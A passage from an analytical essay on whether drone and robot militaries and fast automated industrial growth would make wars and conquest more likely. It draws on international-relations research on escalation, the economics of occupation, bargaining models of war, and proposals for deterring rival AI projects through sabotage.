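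Leaders' own views could matter more than small increases in public support. *Wargame of Drones* (Erik Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites research showing that American presidents and security officials are also more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft.

### When an enemy shoots down a drone

Drones may make clashes more common but less dangerous, according to Lin-Greenberg. A leader who loses a drone has less reason to weaken the enemy or take revenge than one who loses a pilot.

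In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet. Russia responded by bombing supply convoys and Turkish-backed rebels in Syria.

In June 2019, during a tense period with the United States, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone worth $130 million. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the incident didn't lead to war because nobody was on board. President Trump said a person in the drone would have made "a big, big difference". He also said he had called off a strike on Iran because it might have killed 150 people, which he thought was out of proportion to the loss of a drone.

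These incidents differed in other ways too, so Lin-Greenberg ran wargames to isolate the effect. He asked groups of national security professionals to plan a response after an enemy shot down an American aircraft. He told some groups that it was a drone and others that it had a crew, and kept everything else the same. He reports in War on the Rocks that the groups that lost a drone escalated less. He then checked the result with a survey experiment on military officers.

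His earlier summary, *Game of Drones*, presents the theory that drones make conflicts more frequent but limit their intensity. More recently, Space Daily quoted him describing drones as "new rungs on the escalation ladder", which let a government take action that is stronger than a protest but weaker than risking a pilot.

Whether this leads to more wars depends on which effect is larger. If drones made clashes three times as common but each clash was half as likely to become a war, the number of wars would rise by 50 per cent. If clashes only doubled, the number of wars would stay the same. Nobody has good estimates of either number. Autonomous weapons might also leave less time for restraint. In a wargame that RAND published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended.

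The restraint Lin-Greenberg describes also depends on a country losing only machines. An invaded country would lose people, homes and land, so it would have strong reason to fight back. The attacker would lose mostly machines, so it would feel less pressure to take revenge, but also less pressure to stop.

### Russia's losses in Ukraine

Voters can't easily remove an autocrat, so casualties may restrain autocrats less than they restrain elected leaders. Russia's war in Ukraine is the largest recent test of this. Ukraine reports that tens of thousands of Russian soldiers are killed or seriously wounded each month. At that rate, Russia's losses over a few months exceed the Soviet Union's official count of its killed and wounded from more than nine years in Afghanistan. Even if the true figures are half as high, Russia has accepted losses that would probably force most democratic leaders from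 office, and it has gained very little land.

Vladimir Putin, though, has acted as if casualties could hurt him politically. In September 2022, he called up 300,000 reservists, and hundreds of thousands of Russians left the country. For the next three years, his government relied mainly on prisoners and on volunteers attracted by high pay, and it kept most young conscripts out of the fighting in Ukraine. In July 2024, the city of Moscow offered new recruits 1.9 million roubles for signing up, or about $22,000, enough to buy 44 attack drones at $500 each.

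The losses have therefore affected how Russia finds soldiers more than whether it keeps fighting. The prospect of losses also did little to prevent the invasion, because Putin seems to have expected a quick victory. Leaders often start wars believing that few of their soldiers will die. A machine force would make less difference to a leader who believed this than to one who expected a long war or was already fighting one.

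The same may be true in democracies. *Democratic Militarism* argues that low casualties helped make the American wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan possible and help explain why they lasted so long. With a machine force, a failed invasion could go on for as long as factories could replace the machines it lost.

### Rulers who don't need their citizens

A machine force could also change autocracies more fundamentally, by making rulers less dependent on their citizens. Rulers have always needed citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and Binder thinks this need has helped make governments answer to their people. He points out that rulers with large oil incomes can already ignore their citizens, and warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate".

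Oil states offer some evidence about how such rulers treat their neighbours. The political scientist Jeff Colgan found in *Petro-Aggression* (2013) that oil income made countries much more aggressive when revolutionary leaders ruled them, but made little difference otherwise. Saddam Hussein's Iraq, which invaded Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990, fits this pattern. Most of the Gulf monarchies have lived on oil for decades without trying to conquer anyone.

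Oil freed Saddam from depending on taxes, but he still needed soldiers. During the war with Iran, his government gave cars, land and money to the families of the dead, which suggests that even a brutal dictator with oil money worried about their anger. If machines had done the fighting, he would have had little need to buy the consent of soldiers' families.

Soldiers can also threaten the ruler who commands them. Caitlin Talmadge argues in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) that dictators who fear a coup often promote loyal officers over able ones, restrict training and keep commanders from working together. These precautions protect the dictator but make the army fight badly. A dictator who trusted his machines could drop these precautions, and might then win wars that his human army would have lost.

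A dictator with an army of machines would still depend on the engineers who maintained it and the few officials who controlled the software that gave the machines orders. Each of these people would have far more power than an ordinary colonel has now, and one of them might turn the machines on him. A dictator who feared this might keep his best machines around the capital instead of sending them abroad.

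Automation wouldn't necessarily make democracies resemble petrostates. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one. Voters, courts and parliaments might likewise keep their power over an automated economy if they had it beforehand, though Norway's government still needs its citizens' work and taxes, which a government with an automated economy might not.

### Would democracies or autocracies change more?

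In Margulies's data, democracies were about 3 percentage points less likely than other countries to start a dispute involving force in a given year, after allowing for other differences.

Warren's *Volunteer Militaries, the Draft, and Support for War* models how a country's method of recruiting soldiers affects its decision to go to war. A government that needs strong public support starts more wars with a volunteer army, while one that needs only weak support starts more with a conscript army. A likely reason is that a volunteer army spares the people who most want to avoid fighting, so fewer of them oppose the war. An autocrat can ignore their opposition and draft them anyway.

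A machine force would spare everyone, so this reasoning suggests that fewer deaths would change the choices of democracies more than those of autocracies. Lake's view of autocracies suggests the same. He argues that autocrats are likely to be more aggressive than democracies because they and their rich supporters can leave the fighting and the taxes to the poor. Removing burdens that fall on others wouldn't change such a ruler's mind much.

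For autocracies, the bigger change would be in what they could do. They would no longer need to find recruits, keep officers loyal or persuade workers to make weapons. They also have fewer of the restraints that would survive automation, such as a free press and elections that leaders can lose for reasons other than casualties. A democracy with a machine force might therefore carry out more air strikes and small interventions, while an autocracy would be more likely to use such a force to take land.

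### From drone strikes to conquest

The United States has used drones against suspected militants in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia for years with almost no risk to its own forces. Low American casualties made these small attacks easier to repeat, but they didn't make the United States want to own the three countries, so it didn't try to conquer them.

NATO's 1999 war over Kosovo shows that the fear of casualties still matters for ground invasions. The alliance bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without losing anyone in combat, but President Clinton announced at the start that he didn't intend to send American troops to fight on the ground, where many could have died. A machine force would let an attacker carry out the ground invasion that conquest requires with almost no casualties of its own.

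An invasion would still carry many risks that a drone strike doesn't. The defender could bombard the attacker's cities, other countries could stop trading with it, and the occupation could last for decades. Even if fewer deaths made force more attractive, the two governments might settle their dispute without a war. We therefore can't use the small rise in support that Walsh and Schulzke found for drone strikes to predict how many people would support an invasion, or whether a leader would order one.

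Small land grabs are the most likely exception. The political scientist Dan Altman found in 2020 that attempts to conquer whole countries have become rare since 1945, but attempts to seize small territories have continued. Attackers often choose places with few or no defending troops and hope that the other side will accept the loss. Russia took Crimea this way in 2014 with hardly any deaths. A machine force would let an ambitious leader expect few deaths among his own soldiers even in better-defended places, so more targets would seem worth the risk.

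## What would a state with automated industry gain from conquest?

A state whose industry doubled every year would gain little output by conquering a neighbour, because it could build as much at home almost as quickly and with far less risk. It might gain more by seizing oilfields, land or a mine whose owner refused to sell. Its leaders might also want something they couldn't get through growth, such as a province they consider theirs.

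### What Germany took from France

Liberman (1996) argued in *Does Conquest Pay?* that a ruthless occupier can profit from a modern country by crushing opposition and forcing people to collaborate. Many people assume instead that resistance and strikes make such a country cost more to occupy than it brings in. Liberman studied five cases, from Germany's occupation of Belgium in 1914 to Soviet rule in Eastern Europe. He left out the cost of the war itself and the reactions of other countries, and accepted that these usually make conquest unprofitable.

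By Liberman's estimate, France supplied about half of the income Nazi Germany took from occupied Western Europe. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) describes how. Germany charged France "occupation costs" far above what its troops there cost. France credited the money to a German account at the French central bank, and Germany used it to buy French goods at an exchange rate that made them very cheap. The French government raised the money through taxes, bonds and new banknotes, so Germany needed few officials of its own to collect it.

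These payments took about 20 per cent of French output in 1940, 37 per cent in each of the next two years and 55 per cent in 1943. Adjusted for inflation, they totalled 111 per cent of French output in 1939. The yearly shares may be too high because the output figures omit much of the black market, but the payments exclude goods that German troops seized. The historian Alan Milward estimated that the occupied countries gave Germany revenue equal to 40 per cent of its own taxes, and that France provided 42 per cent of their contribution. France alone therefore provided revenue equal to about 17 per cent of Germany's own taxes.

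Germany also took people. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2008), it conscripted 649,000 French civilians for its factories. Together with the prisoners of war who worked there, they made up about a tenth of the French labour force.

### Would a modern economy yield less?

In *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, Brooks (1999) doubted that an occupier could do as well in today's richest countries. He pointed out that Liberman had studied only places that conquerors controlled well enough to exploit. A country that fights hard is less likely to end up in that group, and would probably be harder to exploit if it did. France gave up after six weeks, but Britain might have been much harder to control. In *Vassals can be good for you*, Danchev raised a similar doubt by asking whether conquest was profitable in Chechnya or Bosnia.

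Liberman's only case after 1945, Soviet rule over Eastern Europe, is his weakest. Brooks cites a RAND estimate that the Soviet empire cost as much as 3 per cent of Soviet output in 1980, with almost two thirds of that going to Eastern Europe. In 1988 a report to the Soviet premier put the subsidy to Eastern European countries at $17 billion a year. Liberman answered that these countries spent more than the subsidy on their armies, which served Soviet interests. But nobody knew whether those armies would have fought for the Soviet Union.

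Brooks also argued that rich countries now depend more on knowledge, which is harder to seize than coal or wheat. Skilled people may flee before the occupier closes the border, and machines lose value without the people trained to run them. Investors stop funding risky new products because they expect the occupier to take the profits. Companies have also spread production across many countries, so an occupier might capture a factory but not its suppliers. Brooks thought these effects together had greatly reduced the gains from conquering the most advanced countries. His argument is plausible, but he had no recent conquest of such a country to test it against.

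### What automation would change

Automation would weaken most of Brooks's objections. If AI could run a captured plant, it would matter less that the engineers had fled. The conqueror could also do its research at home, so it wouldn't need investors in the occupied country.

Because production is spread across countries, an army that captured a chip plant would still need foreign chemicals and spare parts to keep it running. A state that could already make all of these itself would have little need to seize a chip plant.

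Automation would also take away much of what the occupiers in Liberman's study gained. Germany profited from France largely because French people kept working, in France or in German factories. A state with millions of robots would have little use for a conquered population's work. It might want the population's factories, but it would have to refit any that relied on human workers. Automated factories would be more useful, unless their owners wiped the control software before they left.

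This could make conquest much crueller. Liberman thought that modern occupiers could make people "work or starve", because few people grow their own food. That is brutal, but it gives the occupier a reason to keep workers alive. An occupier that wanted only the land and the resources under it would have to guard the inhabitants and perhaps feed them while getting nothing in return, so it would save money by driving them out.

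### Metals, oil and land

An automated economy could manufacture its workers, but it would still need ore, oil and land. Binder's figures suggest, however, that most metals would be a poor reason for war. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so if all mined materials doubled in price, the state would spend roughly another 1 per cent of its output on them.

Binder estimates that poorer ores would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year, from roughly 0.79 to 0.77. If a state conquered enough rich mines to avoid this completely, its doubling time would be about eight days shorter. After five years its output would be 10 per cent larger than without the conquest.

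But an economy that lost all its copper would shrink by far more than 1 per cent. Because new mines take so long to open, a state in a hurry might badly want one that was already working. It could usually buy the metal, unless the owner refused to sell. In 1941 the United States, Britain and the Dutch government cut off Japan's oil, and Japan went to war partly to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Export controls on magnets or chips might slow a dangerous state's growth, but they could also give it a reason to attack.

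Oil would be more valuable to capture than most metals. In Binder's model, if plants run round the clock except for maintenance, switching entirely from today's fuels to solar power would lengthen the doubling time from about 0.9 years to 1.5. Growth over five years would then be tenfold instead of 47-fold. No large economy could get the full benefit of avoiding that slowdown from oil, because the world's oil would run short within about two doublings. A small state growing alone could run on captured oil for much longer. Many states could burn their own coal or gas instead.

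Oilfields are also easy to damage. In early 1991, retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells in Kuwait, and crews didn't put out the last of them until November. An automated economy at home could grow by more than half in the same amount of time.

Land would matter most to crowded countries. Suppose a country about the size of the Netherlands, with 40,000 square kilometres of land, uses an average of 100 gigawatts of energy. A solar farm produces about 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so the country would need 10,000 square kilometres of panels to meet its present needs. Covering every field and town would give it only four times as much energy as it uses now, or two doublings. It could also build nuclear power stations, put wind turbines at sea or rent desert abroad for solar farms. But the country that owned the desert could cut off the power, and a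 government that feared this might prefer to own the land itself.

A state's source of income also affects how much it wants territory. *Productive Pacifists* (Markowitz, Mulesky and colleagues, 2020) argues that states which depend on income from land have stronger economic reasons for conquest, and attributes the decline of conquest to the rise of states that earn their income from production. A state in the middle of an industrial explosion would earn almost all its income from production. Once it had used up its best sites, growth would slow and more of its income would go to whoever owned land and minerals. Its leaders might then have more reason to want their neighbours' territory than during the years of fastest growth.

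### Growing instead of conquering

A fast-growing state can measure the value of conquest by how long it would take to build the same amount of industry at home. Liberman thought it conservative to value a conquered economy at half as much as a committed ally's. The table therefore assumes that the attacker gains half of its neighbour's industry, and shows how many months or years of growth this would save.

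| Neighbour's industry compared with the attacker's | Attacker doubles every year | Every 2 years | Every 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter as large | 2 months | 4 months | 4 years |
| The same size | 7 months | 14 months | 15 years |
| Four times as large | 19 months | 3 years | 40 years |

The growth rate in the last column is close to that of rich countries today. A successful conquest could bring such a country gains that would otherwise take decades. A state whose economy doubled every year would save only seven months of growth by conquering a neighbour its own size, not counting the cost of the war.

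The attacker could easily lose more from the war than it gained. If it spent a fifth of its output on fighting for a year, it would lose about two and a half months of growth, which is more than it would gain from conquering the smallest neighbour in the table. If enemy missiles destroyed a third of its factories, it would lose another seven months. Other countries might also stop trading with it. In Davidson's example, a complete end to trade cuts output to a third, which would set the state back 19 months. On these figures, a government that cared only about output would almost always do better not to invade, and it might outgrow its neighbour anyway.

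However, growth also reduces the share of a state's output that a war would take. Suppose a state could defeat an equal neighbour with weapons worth a tenth of its own yearly output. If it attacked at once and suffered no damage, it would gain the equivalent of seven months of growth and spend about five weeks of output on weapons. If it waited three years while its neighbour neither grew nor rearmed, its economy would be eight times as large. Conquest would then bring only about a month of growth, but the weapons would take less than five days of output. Neither the gain nor the expense would matter much to such a rich state, so its leaders could choose war for reasons unrelated to output.

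### The comparison with European colonies

In his online discussion with Davidson, Kokotajlo compared robot factories that a leading country might build abroad with the mines, railways and plantations that Europeans built in their colonies. Much of that building began with fairly peaceful trade. Davidson agreed that the comparison was chilling.

Fast-growing countries don't always leave others alone. Europeans controlled about a tenth of Africa in 1870 and about nine tenths by 1914, while their own industries were growing quickly and could buy most of what they needed. The colonies may not even have made the conquering countries richer. The economic historians Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback concluded in 1986 that Britain's empire was a poor bargain for its taxpayers, although some investors did well. If a few powerful people expect to profit, a country can fight for territory that leaves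 most of its citizens worse off. A company that hoped to run captured mines with its robots might press for such a war.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. British industry took decades to double, so a colony could add something Britain could not soon have built at home. Europeans also depended heavily on the people they ruled. In 1857 Britain's army in India had at least five Indian soldiers for every European, and many of the Indians rebelled that year. A conqueror with a machine force would not need local soldiers or workers. Its rule might look more like the settlement of Australia, where the settlers mostly wanted land and killed or drove off many of the people living there.

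The victims of colonisation were also usually much weaker than a modern state. Few had factories that could make modern weapons, and in the Americas imported diseases killed a large part of the population. A state threatened with conquest today might have missiles that could reach the attacker's power stations. It could also ask other countries to cut off the attacker's supplies, whereas in 1900 few European governments would have punished another for taking African land.

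### What recent conquerors have wanted

Most attempts at conquest since 1945 don't look like attempts to capture an industrial economy. The small land grabs that Dan Altman studied have increasingly targeted places with no inhabitants and no garrison. Seizing rocks in the South China Sea may bring a state fishing grounds or gas, but the rocks have no industry to exploit, as Germany exploited France's.

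Russia's invasion of Ukraine is far larger than these seizures, and a need for resources does not explain it well. Russia was already the world's biggest country by area and exported oil, gas, metals and grain. Seven months before the invasion, Vladimir Putin published an essay claiming that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. He also wanted to keep Ukraine out of NATO. Russia gets some income from captured farmland and coal mines, but having ten times as many factories at home would not have removed either motive.

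Wealth can give a government the means to pursue an old claim. Azerbaijan spent some of its oil income on the drones it used in 2020 to win back territory in and around Nagorno-Karabakh, a poor and mountainous region that other countries recognised as part of Azerbaijan. Azerbaijan took the rest of the region in 2023, and more than 100,000 Armenians fled. China's claim to Taiwan is older than Taiwan's chip industry. If an industrial explosion made China much richer, it would need Taiwan's factories less, but it could also afford a much larger invasion force.

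Leaders gain status from territory as well. Putin's approval rating rose from 65 per cent in January 2014 to 80 per cent in March, the month Russia annexed Crimea, according to the Levada Centre, a Russian pollster. Economic growth may be a poor substitute, because status depends on rank, and two rival countries that both become eight times as rich are still ranked in the same order.

Some wars are still partly about money. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 when it was deep in debt, owed Kuwait billions of dollars and blamed it for driving down the price of oil. In 2024 the M23 rebels, who United Nations experts say are supported by Rwanda, captured one of the world's most important sources of tantalum, a metal used in electronics, at Rubaya in eastern Congo. Neither Iraq nor Rwanda had an automated economy, so growth would have made them rich much more slowly than it would a state that had one.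 These wars are better evidence about states left behind by an industrial explosion, which might seize a mine or an oilfield because they had few other ways to catch up.

A fast-growing state could also want its neighbour's factories just to stop the neighbour from using them. If the neighbour was about to automate and then doubled its output every year, it would have eight times as much industry after three years. A leader who expected that industry to make weapons against him could value capturing it early far more than the seven months of growth in the table.

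## Would rivals and nuclear weapons prevent the war or provoke one?

States with nuclear weapons could probably still prevent their own conquest, however many drones an attacker built, as long as some of their missiles would survive a first strike. Many states without nuclear weapons might give up land in response to threats alone, because they would expect to be defeated and lose more if they fought. War would be most likely while one state was growing stronger so fast that its rivals couldn't trust it to keep a bargain.

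### The range of possible deals

War is destructive, so two governments that knew how a war would end would both do better to agree on that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked what stops them from agreeing.

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory, and the winner of a war would take all of it. A has a 0.7 chance of winning, and each side's losses from fighting would be worth a tenth of the territory. Fighting is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 of the territory to A and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to B. Any split that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves both better off than a war. In general, both prefer a split if A's share is between p − a and p + b, where p is A's chance of winning, and a and b are A's and B's losses from fighting, as shares of the territory.

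A machine force would lower A's costs and might also raise its chance of winning:

| A's army | A's chance of winning | Cost to A | Cost to B | Shares for A that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| Machines that fight as well as the soldiers | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.68 to 0.80 |
| A much larger machine force | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.83 to 0.95 |

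With an army of soldiers, a war is worth only 0.6 to A, so if A already holds 0.65 of the territory, it has no reason to fight. With the larger machine force, a war is worth 0.83, so A will demand at least that much. B would rather hand over almost everything than fight, so there are still deals that both sides prefer to war, though the range is narrower and more favorable to A.

Conquest could therefore become more common without war becoming more common. In March 1939, Hitler told the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, that Germany was about to invade, and Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, threatened to bomb Prague unless Hácha gave in. Hácha signed, and German troops occupied what was left of the Czech lands with almost no fighting. A state with a large machine force might use similar threats to take land from several neighbours.

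The model assumes that the two sides can divide what they are fighting over or compensate each other with payments. Fearon thinks they usually could in principle, but he accepts that nationalism has made it harder for leaders to trade land. A government that regards an island as sacred may refuse to sell half of it at any price.

### Misjudging an army of machines

Deals also fail when governments disagree about who would win, and a smaller disagreement is enough to cause war when the attacker expects to lose less by fighting. Suppose A knows that its large machine force has a 0.85 chance of victory, but B thinks the chance is 0.7. B will concede at most 0.8 of the territory and A will accept no less than 0.83, so they fight. If A had expected fighting to bring losses worth 0.1 of the territory, as it did with soldiers, it would have accepted 0.75 and B's mistake would not have led to war.

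A could try to correct B's mistake by telling the truth, but a weak state would make the same claim. Fearon argues that war can result because governments have private information about their strength and good reasons to misrepresent it. Machines could make this problem worse, because a rival can use satellites to count drones in a depot but not to see how well the software fights, and a convincing demonstration might teach the rival how to defeat it.

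### Would anyone believe a cheap threat?

Deterrence experts have traditionally thought that a threat is more believable when the country making it gives up or risks something by doing so. During the Cold War, the United States kept thousands of soldiers in Germany who could not have stopped a Soviet invasion. Their deaths would have drawn America into the war, which made its promise to defend Europe more convincing.

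Zegart (2014), in *Deterrence in the Drone Age*, argues that drones could reverse this logic. Sending soldiers shows that a government is willing to start fighting, but not that it will continue. A government that can attack every day without losing anyone can more believably threaten to keep attacking for years. She cites an estimate that keeping one American service member in Afghanistan cost $2.1 million a year, which would buy 4,200 attack drones at $500 each. A defender would have less hope of outlasting an army that factories kept replacing than an ordinary one.

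Zegart later surveyed 259 foreign military officers attending American war colleges between 2015 and 2017. According to Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, she concluded that drones make threats more credible when the other side has none. She was studying future drones similar to pilotless fighter jets, not quadcopters. The survey recorded what officers believed, and governments under real threat may act differently.

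Kelly Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto reached a less favourable conclusion about drones in counterterrorism. In a passage quoted in Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021), they accept that drones inflict heavy losses but argue that they make it harder to send clear threats and promise restraint. People won't give in if they expect the attacks to continue anyway. An attacking government can communicate more easily with another government than with a terrorist group, but it would still have trouble promising restraint. If keeping a machine force on the border costs almost nothing, a neighbour that gives up one province has little reason to think the attacker won't demand another.

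### When power shifts quickly

A commitment problem arises when a bargain fails because one side can't credibly promise to honor it after growing stronger. This can lead to a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Fearon stresses that a declining state may attack even if it doesn't fear invasion, because it fears the terms it would have to accept in peacetime once its rival is stronger.

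Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple condition for such a war. Let p be the rising state's chance of winning now, and let Δ be how much that chance will increase. War destroys a share d of everything the two states are dividing. If the declining state fights now, it can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). If it waits, it must give the rising state at least what that state could win by fighting later, which is (p + Δ)(1 − d), and it keeps the rest. For states that care about the distant future almost as much as the present, fighting now is better if:

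Δ(1 − d) > d

Suppose two states start out equally strong, but one doubles its output and forces every year while the other's stay the same. As a rough guide, assume each state's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength.

| Years of doubling | Rising state's strength compared with its rival's | Rising state's chance of winning | The rival gains by attacking at the start if war destroys less than |
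|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 67% | 14% |
| 2 | 4 times | 80% | 23% |
| 3 | 8 times | 89% | 28% |

If the rising state instead grew 5 per cent a year for five years, its chance of winning would reach only 56 per cent. Its rival would gain from a preventive war only if the war destroyed less than about 6 per cent of what the two sides had. Very fast growth can therefore make an attack worthwhile when ordinary growth would not. But even if the rising state became certain to win, a rival that had started out equally strong would gain from attacking only if the war destroyed less than a third of what the two sides had.

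Fearon's version gives the declining state a stronger reason to attack. In his model, it attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > b(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, b is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is how much the next period counts compared with this one. If δ is 0.9 and the rising state's chance goes from 0.5 to 0.8, the left side is 0.22. The right side would be only 0.02 even if war cost the declining state a fifth of the territory's whole long-term value. Fearon's result differs from Powell's because Fearon lets the rising state make the demands, so it takes the whole gain from avoiding war. In Powell's example, the declining state makes the offers and keeps that gain. The table may therefore understate the danger if the rising state demands the whole gain for itself.

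The state with the machine force might also start a preventive war. If it had four times its neighbour's strength, its chance of winning would fall from 80 to 50 per cent once the neighbour caught up. If it expected that to happen, by Powell's condition it would gain from attacking while ahead if the war destroyed less than 23 per cent. A government that doubted its head start would last could have this reason to attack even if it had little use for its neighbour's factories.

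Concessions can have the same effect as growth if they make the other side stronger. Czechoslovakia's border fortifications were mostly in the region it gave up in 1938, which left the rest of the country much easier to threaten. In an industrial explosion, giving up a province with a rare-earth refinery or the main power stations might weaken a state in a similar way. In Powell's model, a single concession can cause a war only if it shifts power a long way, so handing over farmland would probably be safer than handing over a state's only source of magnets.

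Powell also argues that staying armed can cost more than fighting. Suppose two equal states must each spend a fifth of their output on weapons forever to deter each other. If one war would permanently settle their rivalry, end the need for those weapons and destroy less than a fifth of what they have, both would do better to fight. An arms race in machines could become this expensive, though few wars settle a rivalry permanently.

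### Striking first

Surprise could create a commitment problem even if neither side were growing. Machines can attack together at short notice, and they might first target the other side's drone depots and control centres. In Fearon's model, no peaceful split is stable if the advantage of attacking first is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war. Suppose A would win with a probability of 0.65 if it attacked first and 0.5 if it waited for B to attack, an advantage of 0.15. If war costs each side 0.1, the combined cost is 0.2 and peace can hold. If machines cut A's cost to 0.02, the combined cost falls to 0.12 and no peaceful split is stable.

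Fearon doubts that any real crisis has been this bad. European leaders in July 1914 greatly exaggerated the advantage of attacking first, but they had stayed at peace until then while holding the same weapons. He thinks an advantage in attacking first more often makes other disputes worse, by leaving fewer deals that both sides would keep.

### Has fast growth led to war before?

Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, one started to stop a rival from growing stronger. But Britain didn't attack the United States when American industry overtook its own, and nobody attacked China as its economy grew more than tenfold in the three decades after 1990.

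Governments have also considered preventive attacks and decided against them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed threatening or attacking the Soviet Union before it had nuclear weapons, and American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States acted on neither idea. But Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. The attackers could expect to lose little in these cases because they were striking a few buildings in weaker countries.

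*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of war shortly before one state develops it. Factories would shift power more slowly than a sudden jump in AI might, so rivals would have a few years to negotiate instead of a few months, but they would also have longer to prepare an attack.

### Can rivals see the weapons coming?

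The risk of war depends largely on whether rivals can see what the growing state is building. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a government's own military investments. If rivals can see every investment, the threat of a preventive war deters the government from making such investments, and peace lasts. But a government that can hide its programme may try to finish it before anyone can react. Its rivals know this, so they may attack on suspicion.

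Rivals may also attack a state that isn't arming. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly to stop its weapons programmes, then found no stocks of the chemical and biological weapons they had expected.

A robot economy would not fit this pattern well. Rivals could easily see its factories, but they would have little evidence of its government's intentions if it planned to build weapons late. They could threaten to attack unless it stopped building factories altogether, but few governments could accept that demand, because their people would have to give up a much higher standard of living. A threat that works against a missile plant might therefore fail against a thousand ordinary factories, and the rival would then have to attack or back down.

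### Sabotage as a deterrent

A rival might damage a dangerous AI project without invading the country. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang expect states to disable any AI project that might let a rival dominate them. If every government knows this, none will gain by starting such a project. The three call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

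They describe a series of escalating steps. A state would begin by spying, then secretly damage the AI's training or the chips it runs on. If that failed, it could openly hack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and only then bomb the building. The last step would be to attack targets unrelated to AI. They want governments to build data centres far from cities and to explain these steps to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a larger war.

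Data centres are hard to protect. Hypersonic missiles can destroy those above ground, and Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that burying one would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars. Even then, spies among the staff could sabotage it.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better surveillance and computer security could make secret sabotage much harder. Governments would then be able to threaten only missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. Because AI improves gradually, it is also hard to decide when to act. A government may act too late if it waits for proof, or start the war it wanted to avoid if it acts on a rumour. Stopping one training run may delay a rival by only a few months if the rival keeps its researchers and can buy more chips.

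### Are factories easier to stop than data centres?

Factories are easier to find than computer code, but there are far more of them, and they can replace one another. If an industry doubles every year, destroying half of it sets it back by only one year, and destroying 90 per cent sets it back by about three years and four months. To stop the industry from growing, a saboteur would have to destroy half of it every year. Attacks on this scale would belong with general war on the top rung of the escalation ladder that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe.

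The bombing of Germany shows that arms production is hard to stop from the air, but that attacks on a key input can work. German arms production roughly tripled between early 1942 and the summer of 1944 despite heavy Allied raids. But when the Allies concentrated on synthetic fuel plants in 1944, aviation fuel production fell by more than 90 per cent between April and September. A robot economy would also have weak points, such as plants making precision reducers, magnet refineries and large electrical transformers. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that transformers can take years to replace today. A robot economy could make spares faster, but it would need electricity to do so.

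The best time for a rival to stop the factories would be at the start, when a few of them made all the robots and still depended on imported parts. A rival that waited three years would face eight times as many factories. Sabotaging data centres could also halt factories that relied on them for instructions, unless each factory kept its own copy of the AI.

Automated factories would also have few people inside, so bombing one might kill almost nobody. Leaders could find such an attack easier to order, just as they find it easier to shoot down a drone than a crewed aircraft. The factory's owner might also show restraint because so few people had died. But an owner that lost a year's growth could regard the attack as far more serious than the loss of a drone.

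### Why nuclear weapons should prevent conquest

A nuclear-armed state that is losing to a machine force can still destroy the attacker's cities, and more drones at the front don't reduce that threat. The defender needs only a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive an attack to do unacceptable damage in return. One submarine at sea may be enough. In 2010 Britain said that each of its missile submarines would carry at most 40 warheads, and most governments would give up a great deal to avoid being hit by even four of them.

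Powell's condition for preventive war can't be met if war would destroy at least half of what the two sides have, because a state's probability of winning can't rise by more than 1. A large nuclear war would destroy far more than half, so nuclear weapons weaken the motive to attack a rising rival as well as the motive to conquer a falling one.

No nuclear-armed state has been conquered, but several have suffered limited attacks. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory, in 1982. Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held Kashmir in 1999, after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. Ukraine seized part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024. A threat to use nuclear weapons over a small piece of land is hard to believe, because carrying it out could bring nuclear retaliation or turn the rest of the world against the country that did it.

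*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the ability to subdue rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence "subnuclear dominance" and lists next-generation drones among the weapons that might provide it. An attacker with such a force could seize a border district and stop, leaving the defender to choose between accepting the loss and risking its own destruction. After several such seizures, the defender might be much weaker without ever having had a clear reason to use its nuclear weapons.

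Nuclear weapons can also protect an attacker. Fear of nuclear war is one reason NATO countries have armed Ukraine but not sent their armies to fight Russia. A nuclear-armed state with a machine force could invade a neighbour that had no nuclear weapons and warn everyone else to stay out.

### Could mass production defeat a nuclear arsenal?

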